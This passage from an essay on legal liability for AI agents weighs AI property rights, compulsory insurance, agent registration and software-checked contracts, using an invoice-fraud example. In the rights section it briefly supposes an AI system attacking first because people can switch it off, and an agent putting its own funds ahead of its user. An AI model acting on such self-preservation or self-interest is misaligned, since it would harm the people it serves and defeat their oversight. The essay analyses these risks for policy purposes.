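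### Four proposals for filling the gap

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some future AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Their main aim is to prevent conflict. They reason that if an AI system has its own goals and can harm people, and people can switch it off, each side may do best by attacking first. If the two could trade under enforceable contracts, both would have more to gain from peace. An AI system that owned property could also use it to pay damages.

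Kolt's objection to giving AI agents interests of their own applies here, because an AI agent that owned money could put its own balance ahead of its user's. A provider might also misuse the idea by giving its AI agent legal status and $5,000, then telling the manufacturer to collect its $2 million from the agent. The law could prevent this by keeping the provider liable too, but the manufacturer would then sue the provider and gain little from the agent's new status. The proposal makes more sense for the case Salib and Goldstein have in mind, an AI system that no person controls. Even then, victims could collect only if they found both the AI system and its assets.

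**Compulsory insurance.** Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that an injured stranger can collect even if the driver is poor. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also requires the insurer to pay the victim first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI agents would spare victims from working out whether the developer, the provider or the customer was at fault.

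Motor insurance also provides for cases where the defendant is missing. British insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. If 200,000 businesses with AI agents each paid $100 a year into a similar fund, it could cover ten losses of $2 million each year.

Insurers might object that they have decades of data on car accidents but very little on AI agents, and that one bad model update could empty the fund in a day. Legislators could start with a modest limit per victim and have the government cover extreme losses. Fraud would be a harder problem, because a company could blame its own clerk's mistake on an untraceable AI agent. The fund could require the logs and pay only part of each loss, so companies would still have a reason to check their invoices.

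**Registration.** Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent to at least one legal person and having organisations admit only registered agents. This could help even if fraudsters didn't register, just as number plates are useful even though some thieves remove them, because a car without one attracts attention. If the manufacturer's systems accepted electronic invoices only from registered senders, a fraudster would need a stolen identity or a shell company to send the forged invoice, and the manufacturer would at least have a name to investigate. The registered company might have no money, so registration would work best with compulsory insurance. Registration could also burden hobbyists and small firms, who might need an exemption for AI agents that can't make payments.

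**Contracts that software can read.** The same paper proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which software checks each action by a registered AI agent against that agent's legal terms before allowing it. Suppose the invoice AI agent requests a $12,000 payment. The system would look up who is responsible for the agent, find the $10,000 limit in its terms, refuse the payment and record the refusal. If the customer withdrew the agent's authority, the system would refuse every later request. The terms could also refer to the law in force on the day of the action.

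Much of this resembles the payment limits the manufacturer can already set at its bank. The design adds a shared record of who is responsible and under what authority, which would be most useful when AI agents from several companies deal with one another. Software can check an amount or a date, but a term such as "reasonable care" requires judgment, and the cracked pumps would pass every numerical test. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, outside participants and remaining liability under the common law among the limits of their design, and leave testing it in practice as an open question. Companies could reasonably begin with payment limits and expiry dates, and leave the vaguer duties to courts.

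### Rulings and loss records to look for

A trial in the Clorox case would show whether poor performance of a routine task can lift a liability cap, but not how courts treat an AI agent that fails after careful testing. That would take a ruling on a provider that tested its AI agent well, supervised it properly, and still caused a customer losses above the cap. If the court enforces the cap, customers will need exceptions to it that apply when specified events occur. A final judgment in *Mobley* would show whether a seller is liable for decisions its customers handed to its software, and the California case could show how specific a warning a developer needs before a court calls an attack foreseeable.

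Few disputes over who pays will reach a judgment, because most companies settle privately. Loss records would therefore be more useful than rulings. For each loss, an insurer could record the amount, the liability cap, what each party paid, how long payment took, and whether anyone identified the deployer.

Suppose the records covered 100 losses, ten of $2 million each and the rest below $600,000. With a cap of $600,000, the ten large losses would leave customers at least $14 million short, and raising the cap to $1.8 million could recover $12 million of that. But if customers with small losses were also recovering only half their money, they would need better evidence or a provider with insurance more than a higher cap. If most of the unrecovered money had gone to senders nobody could trace, no change to the contract would recover it, and customers would do better to support a compensation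 fund and tighten the checks on their own payments.
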